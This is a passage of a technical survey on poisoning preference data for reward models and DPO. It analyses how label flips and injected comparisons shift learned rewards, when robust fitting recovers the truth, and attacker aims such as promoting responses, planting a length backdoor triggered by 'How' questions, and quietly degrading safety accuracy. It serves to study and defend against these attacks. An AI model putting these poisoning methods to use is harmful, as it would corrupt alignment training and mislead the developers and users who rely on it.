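Comparing gradients without the inverse Hessian takes less compute than using influence functions. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested both methods on about 8,500 human judgements of short summaries, using a reward model with one billion parameters. Gradient similarity was about as bad as random choice at finding harmful labels. Influence functions did better, but deleting the worst 10% of labels raised accuracy by only 1.5%, which was not statistically significant.

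Gradient similarity was better than influence at finding helpful labels. Removing the 30% it ranked most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left accuracy at about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that harmful labels lie where the loss curves sharply, so a method that doesn't account for curvature scores them wrongly.

A method that estimates the effect of one label well can still fail for many labels together. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used gradient similarity to estimate how much each of 5,000 comparisons would help on validation data. It split them into three equal groups by this score and continued DPO training on each group separately. The lowest-scoring group made the model worse on test data, as predicted. The highest-scoring group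 helped at first, but then the test loss rose, because training widened the gaps on a few pairs and narrowed them on many others. The middle group worked best. The paper also found that the same comparison could help one model and harm another, as we'd expect if each network's gradients take the place of fixed features.

Attack results give some support to the idea that nearby labels matter most. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that flipping the comparisons most similar to a target often worked about as well as choosing flips with gradients and an inverse Hessian, and sometimes better. But the best method varied by task.

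### What happens with random errors

The linear account predicts that random label errors mainly shrink score gaps. Flipping a random share ε of the labels pushes the weights against the average feature difference. When the gaps are small, this multiplies every weight by about 1 − 2ε, so flipping 25% of the labels halves the gaps without changing the order. When the gaps are larger, flipping a smaller share of the labels is enough to halve them.

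In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic-HH and trained two kinds of reward model. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and about 33% for Gemma-2-2B (two billion). At 10% corruption, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. These results broadly fit the prediction, although the larger model's gap shrank less with corruption than a linear fit's would.

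The model's ordering of responses changed more than its accuracy did. At 10% corruption, 11% of its preferences reversed, and at 50% corruption, 44% did. Reversals that fix errors offset reversals that create them when accuracy is calculated, so a developer who monitors only accuracy can miss both.

One of Wu's results contradicts the linear account. After half the labels were swapped, the labels as a whole favoured no feature on average, yet the correlation between the network's scores and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

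Wu's results also contradict the linear model on which flipped labels do the most damage. In a linear model with small gaps, flipping a pair lowers the average gap in proportion to that pair's own gap, so flipping clear-cut pairs should be worse than flipping close ones. But in Wu's experiments, swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. For DeBERTa, the share of reversed preferences was 40% after the small-gap swaps and 23% after the large-gap swaps.

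The effect of noise also varies by topic. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the labels with random ones lowered a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test set, from 84.3% to 75.7%. Accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions stayed above 74% in every test except the one where all the labels were random. The paper suggests that safety preferences give a clearer signal.

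### Evidence that errors cross prompts

Tests with planted shortcuts are closer to the attacker's case, because they link a preference to one feature that appears on many prompts. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added a sycophantic phrase to part of a preference dataset so that it became a strong but unreliable sign of a good response. Of the methods tested, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model was generally the least accurate on natural examples, particularly when contamination was heavy. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) planted a link between correct answers and the phrase "Yes, you are right" and counted how often trained models used the phrase on test prompts. Both experiments changed the text as well as the preference signal, so they resemble injection more than label flips.

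In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on human labels, used them to label more data, and trained larger models on those imperfect labels. The larger models often beat the small ones on new examples from the same dataset, but much of that advantage could disappear on other datasets. In one test with Qwen models trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, the advantage was 1.48 percentage points on the same dataset and 0.52 on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset.

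Le and colleagues suggest that training moved the larger model's internal features towards patterns specific to the first dataset. When they penalized this movement, transfer usually improved. The penalty raised one UltraFeedback-trained model's advantage over its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. This suggests that a formula that assumes fixed features can misjudge how far a preference, true or false, will spread.

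None of these measurements isolates how poisoned labels on some prompts change a reward model's scores on others. Wu made random swaps across the whole dataset, and Le and colleagues studied errors made by a weaker model, not by an attacker. A direct test would train two reward models from the same starting point on data that differs only in the labels for one group of prompts, then compare their scores on all the other prompts.

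## What takes the place of the comparison graph when items have features?

When items have features, the feature covariance takes the place of the comparison graph. A sparse cut, where few comparisons connect two groups of items, corresponds to a direction in feature space that few comparisons give information about. An attacker who concentrates false labels on such a direction can do far more damage than expected from the overall poison rate.

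### A separate clique for every prompt

Reward-model data also has a comparison graph, but it is split into thousands of disconnected pieces. An annotator who ranks *K* responses to a prompt compares every pair of them, so those responses form a clique, a group in which an edge connects every pair. Normally no edge connects responses to different prompts. With one list per prompt, InstructGPT's 33,000 training prompts give 33,000 separate cliques of four to nine responses.

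Most of these edges rest on a single label. Ouyang and colleagues assigned most comparisons to a single contractor to save money. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the same choice, made to collect as many labels as possible. When three labelers judged the same pair, their majority vote agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler.

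The theorem from Agarwal and colleagues requires honest edges to outnumber corrupted ones across every cut. A cut between two prompts has no edges, so the condition fails there even on clean data. That failure is harmless if we only want to rank responses to the same prompt. But the condition also fails inside any prompt whose ranking an attacker has reversed, because every edge in that clique is then false. Reversing one ranking in 33,000, a poison rate of 0.003%, makes the free scores for that prompt unrecoverable even if the labels on the other 32,999 prompts are honest. Any poison rate above zero can therefore make some of the free scores unrecoverable.

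A partial reversal is enough for the attacker. In a nine-way clique, each response has eight edges, and moving it four places makes half of them false, which is enough to break the majority.

More rankings of each list would help. If three different contractors ranked every list, one dishonest contractor could never outvote the other two, but the labels would cost three times as much.

Developers could also connect the cliques by asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts, but free scores would need many of these comparisons. Sun and colleagues give a minimum of *N* log *N* comparisons for *N* responses, which is about 1.15 million for 100,000 responses if we ignore constants. A dataset that uses each of those responses once has only 50,000 comparisons.

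Recent theory for uneven graphs doesn't close this gap. Han and colleagues prove that the fitted scores converge on any sequence of comparison graphs whose spectral gap grows faster than $(\log n)^2$, where *n* is the number of items, provided the true scores stay within a fixed range. In a random design, some pairs can be far more likely to be compared than others, as long as *np* also grows faster than $(\log n)^2$, where *p* is the probability that the least likely pair is compared. For 100,000 items, $(\log n)^2$ is about 133, so each response would need to be compared with at least on the order of 133 others. In typical data, each response is compared with between one and eight others, and a graph made of separate cliques has a spectral gap of zero.

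### Why free scores have to go

A model could, in principle, keep a free score for every response and add shared features on top. Statisticians use such models in sports. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, adds a shared effect γ for the circumstances $z_{ijk}$ of the *k*th match between *i* and *j*, such as which team plays at home:

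$$P(i\succ j)=\sigma(u_i-u_j+z_{ijk}^\top\gamma)$$

This works because the circumstances change while the team stays the same. If a team wins at home and loses away, its own score can't explain the difference, so the results are evidence about home advantage. But Yan points out that γ is not identifiable if $z_{ijk}$ is the difference between fixed attributes of the two items, and response features are fixed attributes. In the egg example, we could add 1 to the weight on steps and subtract each answer's number of steps from its free score without changing any predicted probability.

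*High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for rankings with free item scores and many shared covariates, of which at most $d_0$ matter. The comparison graph must be connected, and any $2d_0$ columns of covariate differences must remain linearly independent after we remove everything that item scores could explain. Ordinary preference data fails both requirements.

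Reward models avoid the problem by dropping the free score for each item. Fang and colleagues describe reward modelling as a covariate model in which every item-specific score is zero and a shared nonlinear function replaces the linear effect. The shared function connects the cliques, but developers then have to assume that it can express everything that makes one response better than another.

A shared parameter is also harder to move. In a league of 100 teams that each play each other once, 99 matches determine a team's own score, while all 4,950 matches affect the estimate of home advantage. An attacker therefore needs many more false results to move home advantage than to move one team's score by the same amount.

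### From edges to feature differences

We can express the comparison graph in terms of features by giving each item a one-hot vector. The feature difference *v* for a comparison of *i* with *j* has a 1 in position *i*, a −1 in position *j* and zeros elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues note that the feature covariance is then exactly the graph Laplacian, the matrix from which graph theorists calculate the spectral gap and effective resistance.

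For the original egg data, with four comparisons between A and B and four between B and C, the sum of the outer products is

$$\Sigma=\sum_i v_iv_i^\top=\begin{pmatrix}4&-4&0\\-4&8&-4\\0&-4&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0, 4 and 12. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction (1, 1, 1), which adds the same constant to every score and so changes no comparison. The next eigenvalue, 4, is the spectral gap, and it shows how well the data measures the worst-measured of the remaining directions. A graph made of separate pieces has one zero eigenvalue for each piece, so InstructGPT's graph would have 33,000 of them.

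With general features, Σ has a zero eigenvalue for every direction in which the compared responses never differ. Some of these directions are harmless. For example, a feature that depends only on the prompt cancels when we compare two responses to that prompt. Others matter because a new pair of responses may differ along them. The counterpart of the spectral gap is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ on the identifiable subspace, which is spanned by the feature differences between compared responses.

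*Leverage* takes the place of effective resistance. The leverage of a pair with feature difference *u* is $u^\top\Sigma^{+}u$, where $\Sigma^{+}$ is the inverse of Σ on the identifiable subspace. With one-hot features, leverage equals the effective resistance between the two items. In the egg data, this is 1/4 between A and B and 1/2 between A and C, because the path from A to C through B has two links. With the number of steps as the only feature, Σ is the single number 8, and the leverage for A and B falls to 1/8 because all eight labels now help estimate that gap. The tyre answers D and E, which differ by three steps, have leverage 9/8, whereas the graph alone gives no finite value for them. The shared feature connects the two prompts, but the large leverage shows how far the prediction extrapolates.

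For a comparison already in the data, the same formula gives the leverage of its label, a number between 0 and 1. In a least-squares fit, leverage is the share of a change in the label that shows up in the fitted value for that comparison. The leverages of all comparisons add up to the number of identifiable parameters. With free scores and isolated pairs that annotators label once, every comparison has a leverage of 1, so the fit follows each label. With 1,000 shared features and 50,000 comparisons, the average leverage is at most 0.02, but a few comparisons can still have leverage close to 1 because they are the only ones that measure some direction.

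A cut is a special kind of direction, given by a vector *u* with a 1 for every item in a group *S* and a 0 for every other item. The product $u^\top v$ is 1 or −1 if the comparison *v* crosses the cut and 0 otherwise, so summing $(u^\top v)^2$ over all comparisons gives the number that cross the cut.

| Fixed items | Items with features |
|---|---|
| Graph Laplacian | Feature covariance |
| Adding a constant to every score | Moving the parameters in a direction that no comparison measures |
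| Second-smallest eigenvalue of a connected graph | Smallest eigenvalue on the identifiable subspace |
| Effective resistance between two items | Leverage of their feature difference |
| Cut between two groups | Direction in feature space |
| Sparse cut | Rarely measured direction |

In a comparison graph, every one-hot feature difference has the same length, so each comparison across a cut counts equally. This useful property is lost with general features, where a comparison between two very different responses can outweigh several comparisons between similar ones.

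### A majority condition for features

We can derive a feature version of cut-majority by adapting an argument that Karmalkar and Price (2018), in *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression*, use for linear regression. Assume that the reward is linear with true parameters θ*, and that each clean pair comes with its exact log-odds, $y_i=v_i^\top\theta^*$. An attacker can replace the log-odds of a given set of pairs with any numbers. We fit θ by least absolute deviations, which means minimizing

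$$\sum_i|y_i-v_i^\top\theta|$$

This fit recovers θ*, whatever the attacker writes on the corrupted pairs, exactly when every measured direction *u* satisfies

$$\sum_{i\ \text{clean}}|u^\top v_i|>\sum_{i\ \text{corrupted}}|u^\top v_i|$$

When the parameters move from θ* to θ* + *u*, the total error on the clean pairs rises by the left-hand sum, because θ* fits those pairs perfectly. By the triangle inequality, the error on the corrupted pairs falls by at most the right-hand sum. The condition therefore ensures that the total error rises in every direction that some comparison measures, so θ* is the unique best fit, apart from shifts in unmeasured directions.

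The condition is also necessary. If it fails for some *u*, the attacker can give each corrupted pair the log-odds $v_i^\top(\theta^*+u)$. The false parameters θ* + *u* then fit the corrupted pairs perfectly, and their total error on the clean pairs is no larger than the error of θ* on the corrupted ones, so they fit the data at least as well as the true parameters do.

For one-hot features, the condition reduces to counting edges across cuts. Setting *u* to 1 on a group of items and 0 elsewhere gives the cut-majority condition for that group. Conversely, we can build any *u* from cuts. For each threshold *t*, let $S_t$ be the set of items whose value of *u* is above *t*. An edge between *i* and *j* crosses the cut around $S_t$ while *t* lies between $u_i$ and $u_j$, an interval of length $|u_i-u_j|$. If honest edges outnumber corrupted ones at every threshold, the sum of $|u_i-u_j|$ must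 be larger over honest edges. Han and colleagues use the same decomposition to relate voltage differences to graph connectivity.

For fixed items, Agarwal and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm could handle every graph that satisfies cut-majority. The derivation shows that least absolute deviations can if honest labels are exact and we first discard labels of 0 or 1, which can't be honest. The fit is efficient because it is a linear program. The result doesn't cover finite data, where honest labels are noisy.

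For general features, the condition depends on the size of the feature differences as well as their number. Suppose ten clean comparisons each have a feature difference of 1 along some direction, and three corrupted comparisons each have a difference of 5 along it. The sums are 10 and 15, so the attacker wins even though only three of the 13 comparisons are false. A method that chose the parameters contradicting the fewest labels would still find the truth, because the true parameters fit ten comparisons and the false ones fit only three.

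*Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (2025) covers this second kind of method. Full recovery from any *q* corrupted measurements is possible exactly when every direction affects more than 2*q* measurements. If some directions affect 2*q* or fewer, the method still recovers everything the data would determine no matter which 2*q* measurements were removed. But finding the explanation with the fewest bad labels is NP-hard in general, so least absolute deviations is a practical substitute, and this substitution gives large feature differences their extra weight.

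How much corruption the feature condition allows depends on how evenly the data covers the directions. Karmalkar and Price study features drawn independently from a normal distribution, which covers all directions equally. The attacker does best by corrupting the comparisons with the largest values of $|u^\top v|$, and the largest 23.9% of these values make up half of their sum. Given enough data, least absolute deviations therefore recovers the parameters when less than 23.9% of the labels are false, and can fail above that. This is close to the one-quarter threshold for random graphs, but that threshold is a share of the edges at each item, while the 23.9% is a share of all comparisons.

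Real feature differences are less even than the normal assumption implies. *Regularization of ℓ1 minimization for dealing with outliers and noise* (Flores and Briceño-Arias, 2013) replaces that assumption with a calculation for any given data. For *k* corrupted observations, it defines a constant $c_k$ as the smallest share of the absolute sum that the clean observations can hold, over all directions and all choices of *k* observations. The fit survives any *k* corruptions when $c_k$ is above one half. With many features, however, checking every direction and choice is itself a hard problem.

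All of this assumes that the attacker changes only the labels. An attacker who injects comparisons also chooses their features, and one comparison with a large enough feature difference can outweigh all the clean ones. Flores and Briceño-Arias cite a proof that, in this setting, least absolute deviations can't guarantee robustness to even a tiny share of corrupted data. Zhu and colleagues assume a cap on the length of the feature vectors, which limits the influence of one injected comparison. Some defences discard comparisons whose feature vectors are too long.

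### Why single labels weaken the condition

The derivation requires exact log-odds, which preference datasets don't contain. If a pair is compared only once, the winner's empirical log-odds are infinite. If annotators prefer a response 75% of the time, a quarter of their honest single labels give log-odds with the wrong sign.

Noise on the clean labels removes the guarantee of exact recovery. If clean observation *i* has an error of $\delta_i$, the same argument shows only that the error in the fitted parameters, $u=\hat\theta-\theta^*$, satisfies

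$$\sum_{i\ \text{clean}}|u^\top v_i|-\sum_{i\ \text{corrupted}}|u^\top v_i|\le 2\sum_{i\ \text{clean}}|\delta_i|$$

When clean comparisons barely outweigh corrupted ones in some direction, the left side grows slowly with *u*, so the bound allows a large error in that direction. Flores and Briceño-Arias conclude that least absolute deviations works very well when a few observations are extreme but poorly when all of them have ordinary noise.

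Collecting unlimited labels for each pair wouldn't restore exact recovery if the attacker could flip individual labels. Flipping one in 15 of the labels that favour the better response would lower its win share from 75% to 70%, and its log-odds from 1.10 to 0.85. An attacker could do this to every pair, leaving none clean, and the labels would look like those of honest annotators with slightly weaker preferences. The cut-majority theorem excludes this attack because it assumes that the attacker leaves enough edges untouched.

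Binary labels also restrict the attacker, who can mark the wrong item as the winner but can't claim odds of a million to one. By the flip identity, each flip adds exactly one feature difference to the gradient of the logistic loss. An ordinary logistic fit therefore has no threshold below which flips are harmless, but a few flips do limited damage in a well-measured direction.

### Ninety comparisons for one feature and ten for another

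A dataset of 100 comparisons shows how much coverage matters. In 90 of them, the two responses differ by one unit of feature A and not in feature B. In the other ten, they differ by one unit of B and not in A. If the scores are close to zero, the model gives each label a probability of about one half, so each comparison adds about 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to the Hessian's diagonal entry for the feature that differs. These entries total about 22.5 for A and 2.5 for B.

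By the spread formula, five flips that push in the same direction move A's weight by 5/22.5, or about 0.22, and B's weight by 5/2.5, or 2. The poison rate is 5% in both cases. We can check the estimate by refitting the model after each attack, assuming the honest labels split evenly on both features so that both weights start at zero.

| Labels flipped | A, estimated shift | A, shift after refitting | B, estimated shift | B, shift after refitting |
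|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 2.00 | Unlimited |

Five flips change the odds for a pair that differs by one unit of A from even to 1.25 to one. For B, the estimate gives odds of 7.4 to one, but the true effect is larger. All ten labels now point the same way, so the best-fitting weight is infinite, and only regularization or early stopping would keep it finite.

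The majority condition gives the same threshold. If these comparisons came with exact log-odds, least absolute deviations would recover both weights after any four corruptions but not after five, because five is half of the comparisons that measure B. It could still recover A's weight after up to 44 corruptions. A method that minimized the number of bad labels would have the same limits here, and it would still recover A's weight correctly when it could no longer recover B's.

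Sampling error from honest labels is also larger for B, but only by a factor of three, with a standard error of 0.63 compared with 0.21 for A. B has one-ninth as many comparisons as A. Standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, while the effect of a fixed number of flips is inversely proportional to the number itself, so each flip has nine times the effect on B.

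When features overlap, it is easy to miss a direction that few comparisons cover. In a set of 100 comparisons, for example, length and detail might always differ by one unit each, with the longer response more detailed in 95 comparisons and less detailed in the other five. Only those five show whether people would trade detail for length, even though both features seem well covered because they differ in every comparison. If three of these five labels were false, they would outnumber the honest ones.

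Real datasets have such directions too. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, so a preference that arises only in other languages would have to be learned from less than 4% of it. Choosing comparisons more evenly would help, and Zhu and colleagues suggest adding pairs whose feature differences the existing data covers worst. In the example, ten more honest comparisons for B would halve the effect of each flip on B's weight, while ten more for A would reduce the effect on A's weight by only a tenth.

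### Error bounds with honest labels

Theory for linear reward models already includes coverage, although it assumes honest labels. If Σ now stands for the average feature covariance, the earlier bound from Zhu and colleagues implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the score gap for a feature difference *u* satisfies

$$|u^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^*)|\le C\sqrt{u^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}u}\ \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2}$$

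The first square root is the coverage term. The small constant λ keeps the bound finite in directions the data doesn't cover. With λ close to zero, the coverage term is about 1.05 for a pair that differs by one unit of A in the example and 3.16 for a pair that differs by one unit of B. The second square root is the same for every pair and shrinks as the number of comparisons *n* grows. *B* is a limit on the size of the parameters. The bound also holds when annotators compare responses to different prompts.

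Poor coverage can harm the trained policy even when nobody tampers with the data. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four possible responses in which a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, no matter how many comparisons it is trained on. They fix this with *pessimism*, evaluating each policy by the lowest value that is plausible given the data. The loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. This guarantee depends on how well the data covers the responses that the best policy would choose, so poor coverage elsewhere does less harm.

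Pessimism doesn't account for false labels. Flipping a label changes *v* to −*v*, which leaves $vv^\top$ and therefore Σ unchanged. The attack moves the fitted score but doesn't widen the pessimistic margin, which is computed from Σ. Injecting false comparisons in a rare direction can even shrink the margin around the wrong score, because the extra comparisons raise that direction's measured coverage.

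For neural networks, coverage is harder to define because the features change during training. The convergence theorem from Sun and colleagues avoids this because its embeddings are fixed. Its main factor shrinks as *n* raised to the power

$$-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}$$

where *d* is the length of the embedding, β measures how smooth the true reward is and α is another regularity constant. With β = 2, α = 1 and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the exponent is about −0.001. A thousand times as much data would then reduce this factor by less than 1%. The theorem therefore can't tell a developer how much data is enough.

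The theorem also measures error as an average over comparisons like those in the training data. A direction that appears in one comparison in a thousand contributes little to that average, so a reward model can predict preferences accurately overall and still get that direction wrong.

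## What can an attacker aim at when the target is a function?

An attacker who targets a fixed list wants to change the order of its items. A reward model has no such list because it can score any response to any prompt. The attacker might instead try to raise the score of one response or one kind of response, corrupt the scores on one topic, or control the policy that developers train with the scores. These attacks can leave the order of ordinary test responses almost unchanged, so ranking metrics can miss them.

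### A new order for a fixed list

For fixed items, *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* defines the aim as a set of acceptable results. An attacker who wants item $i_0$ to win accepts any ranking with that item first, which means any fitted scores with

$$u_{i_0}\ge\max_{i\ne i_0}u_i$$

A stricter attacker wants one particular ranking of all the items. The paper measures success with *reciprocal rank* and Kendall's τ. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position the chosen item reaches, so second place gives 1/2. Kendall's τ compares the whole output ranking with the one the attacker wanted.

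The two metrics can give very different values. Suppose an election has 14 candidates and the attacker wants to move the fourth-placed candidate to first. This changes the order of only 3 of the 91 pairs, so before any attack, τ between the honest result and the attacker's target is 0.93, while the reciprocal rank is 0.25.

The paper also points out that rank aggregation has no separate test phase. Aggregation combines all the comparisons into one ranked list, which is the final product, so both metrics cover everything the attack could have changed. Developers will use a reward model, however, to score responses written after training, so its scores for the training responses are only a by-product.

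### Five aims for a reward model

The closest counterpart to winning an election is *promotion*, which means raising one response above most others. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu and colleagues have the attacker maximize

$$W(c)=\Pr_{z\sim P}\big[r(c)\ge r(z)\big]$$

Here *c* is the target response with its prompt, *z* is another prompt and response drawn at random from a distribution *P*, and *r* is the reward model trained on the poisoned labels. *W* = 0.95 means that the target scores at least as high as 95% of the alternatives. With several targets, the attacker adds up their probabilities. *Demotion* means minimizing *W* instead, for example to bury accurate information about vaccines. If the attacker mainly wants to affect the trained policy, *P* should contain only responses to the same prompt, since the policy never chooses between answers to different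 prompts.

Other attackers care about a property that many responses share. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, study an attacker who wants longer answers, which cost more when a company charges by the token. One of their measures is how often the reward model prefers the longer of two test responses:

$$\Pr\big[r(x,y)>r(x,y')\mid \mathrm{len}(y)>\mathrm{len}(y')\big]$$

Wang and colleagues also study a *backdoor*, which changes the model's behaviour only when a prompt contains a trigger, in their case a question that begins with "How". The attacker wants the probability above to rise on prompts with the trigger and stay the same on all others. A linear reward can do this only if one of its features combines the trigger with length. A feature for the trigger alone cancels, as any feature of the prompt does, and a feature for length alone has the same weight on every prompt.

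An attacker may also want to make the model worse at one topic without affecting the rest. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons and tested them on safety and chat questions. The clean models scored 92% to 95% on safety and 89% on chat. If $A_T$ is accuracy on the chosen topic and $A_O$ is accuracy on everything else, we can write the aim as

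$$\min A_T(r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A_O(r)\ge A_O(r_{\text{clean}})-\eta$$

where η is the loss on other topics that the attacker will accept. Shi and colleagues report that flipping a small, carefully chosen set of labels substantially lowered the safety score with a negligible effect on chat.

The most demanding aim is to lead the trained policy to a particular target. Yang and colleagues look for the smallest set of flips *F* that brings the policy $\hat\pi$ trained on the poisoned data within a tolerance *t* of the attacker's policy $\pi^\dagger$:

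$$\min|F|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\hat\pi-\pi^\dagger\|_1\le t$$

When *t* is zero, this fixes the relative probability of every pair of responses to every prompt, whereas a promotion attack only fixes how one response compares with the others.

### Does an attack planned on a sample work on new responses?

An attacker can't calculate *W* exactly, because *P* covers responses that don't exist yet. Wu and colleagues replace *W* with the share of *N* sampled responses that the target beats. They prove that, with a large enough sample, an attack planned with this estimate works almost as well as one planned with *W* itself.

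The proof treats the attack as a learning problem. Each set of flips leads to one trained reward model, and each model sorts responses into those that the target beats and those that beat it. Choosing the best attack is therefore like choosing the best classifier from a family. If the possible reward functions form a vector space of dimension *d*, this family has a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of at most *d* + 1, which limits how many different ways it can sort a set of examples. A standard learning theorem then says that the classifier that does best on the sample is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of the best possible on *P*, provided that

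$$N>\frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2(d+1)\ln\frac{12}{\varepsilon}+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)$$

For a linear reward, *d* is the number of features. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 700,000 sampled responses for ten features and about 250 million for 4,096. The theorem doesn't directly cover neural networks of a fixed size, because they don't generally form a vector space. The sum of two such networks may need a larger one.

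The dependence on *d* comes partly from the method of proof. An attacker with a limited budget has finitely many possible attacks, so we can count those instead. If a dataset has 30,000 comparisons and the attacker can flip at most 90, there are about $e^{610}$ possible attacks. Suppose each attack produces a single trained model and the attacker draws fresh responses independently of the training data. Then, by Hoeffding's inequality, about 123,000 responses give the same guarantee for any architecture, including a neural network.

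This is good news for the attacker, but the theorem leaves three difficulties:

- It doesn't say that a good attack exists. If the best possible set of flips raises the target above only 20% of responses, planning on a sample will do no better.
- It concerns the best attack on the sample, which is hard to find. The attacks that Wu and colleagues tested are heuristics.
- It assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the sample. Policy training changes that distribution, since the policy writes more of whatever scores highly.

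In Wu and colleagues' language-model test, the data had a limited set of prompts and responses, so many of the compared responses were identical. They give this repetition as a main reason why so few flips were enough. Success on such data is weaker evidence about unseen responses than success on varied data would be.

### Flips that add up to a required vector

For DPO with a log-linear policy, Yang and colleagues turn the search for flips into a problem of adding vectors. Let $\theta^\dagger$ be the parameters of the target policy, and let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean training loss at that point. Training will settle at $\theta^\dagger$ only if the gradient there is zero. By the flip identity, each flipped label adds the fixed vector $\beta v_i$ to the gradient, so the attacker needs flips with

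$$\beta\sum_{i\in F}v_i=-g^\dagger$$

We can check this on the egg, oven and tyre example, which uses a linear reward and so has no factor β. Suppose the attacker wants D and E, the two tyre answers, to have equal scores. The attacker must then lower the weight on steps from 1.10 to 0.41, which is the weight on warnings. At these target weights, the model gives A a 60% chance of beating B, although 15 of the 20 labels favour A. The steps entry of the clean gradient is −15 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.6 = −3, and the warnings entry is 0. Each flipped egg label adds (1, 0), so the attacker needs exactly three flips, the same number we found earlier by refitting the model.

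The sum doesn't have to be exact. Yang and colleagues include a regularization term that makes the loss strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least *m* in every direction. If the flips leave a gradient of length at most ε at the target, the trained parameters are within ε/*m* of it. With *d* features, this puts the policy within the tolerance *t* whenever ε is at most $mt/(2\sqrt d)$.

The same equation gives a minimum number of flips. Yang and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than 1, so a feature difference can't be longer than 2, and one flip moves the gradient by at most 2β. To cancel all but ε of $g^\dagger$, the attacker therefore needs

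$$|F|\ge\frac{\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

A smaller β reduces each flip's effect on the DPO gradient, but it also reduces the honest labels' contribution to $g^\dagger$ by the same factor. The bound therefore doesn't imply that a smaller β makes DPO safer.

The bound is only a necessary condition. It assumes that every flip has the largest possible effect in exactly the direction the attacker needs, so a real attack may need many more flips or may be impossible.

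### Targets out of reach

The attacker can flip each label only once and can't choose the feature differences, so only some sums of those differences are possible. The egg and oven data has 40 labels and about a trillion combinations of flips, but these produce only 441 different fits because labels on the same pair are interchangeable. The attacker can only approximate a target weight that falls between two of these fits. If the attacker wanted the model to favour jokes and no compared answers differed in humour, no flip would help.

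Yang and colleagues note that deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is NP-hard in general. Even with one feature, the attacker has to find numbers in a fixed list that add up to a given total, which is the subset-sum problem.

This hardness gives developers little protection, because an attacker can accept an approximate answer. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies an easier version in which the attacker can change the probability of each label by any amount. With fixed features, finding the smallest attack is then a convex problem, or a linear program if size is measured by the total change. A linear program with *d* equality constraints has an optimal solution in which at most *d* variables lie strictly between their limits. So if each pair has one label and the dataset has far more comparisons than features,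 that solution either completely flips or leaves alone almost every label.

Kusaka and colleagues also show that different sets of label changes can produce the same reward function. With fixed features, the changes affect the reward function only through their sum, after each is multiplied by the feature difference between the two answers. For example, flipping one comparison between answers that differ by three steps has the same effect as flipping three comparisons between answers that differ by one. A known attack can therefore use more flips than its goal requires, especially when the dataset is large and the features are few.

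The training method also limits which policies an attacker can target. Kusaka and colleagues point out that a target policy must be optimal for some reward that the developer's model can represent. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), which considers an attacker who adds comparisons, gives a stricter condition for RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The target must be deterministic, always giving the same response to the same prompt. With the penalty, and for DPO, both the target and the reference policy must be log-linear.

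Yang and colleagues explain that the equation guarantees less for neural networks. A zero gradient at the target means training could stop there, but it might never reach that point. If developers train a separate reward model, the false scores also have to influence policy training before they affect what the policy writes.

### Real preference data has many similar directions

Yang and colleagues also tested the theory on Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset of human choices between responses. They used a small language model with fixed weights to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained a log-linear DPO policy on 20,000 pairs. They then calculated the vector that each flip would add to the gradient.

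How far several flips can push depends on how similar their vectors are. Similarity here is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and μ is the highest similarity between any two in the dataset. If no vector is longer than *B*, the sum of *K* of them is no longer than

$$B\sqrt{K+\mu K(K-1)}$$

If $\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon$ is greater than this, no attack with *K* flips can succeed, whatever search method the attacker uses. Yang and colleagues measured μ in two groups of 401 comparisons, one chosen at random and the other for low similarity. The table shows the limit for ten flips, calculated from their values.

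| Flip vectors | μ | Farthest that ten flips could push, in units of *B* |
|---|---|---|
| All at right angles | 0 | 3.2 |
| Low-similarity group | 0.263 | 5.8 |
| Random group | 0.807 | 9.1 |
| All identical | 1 | 10 |

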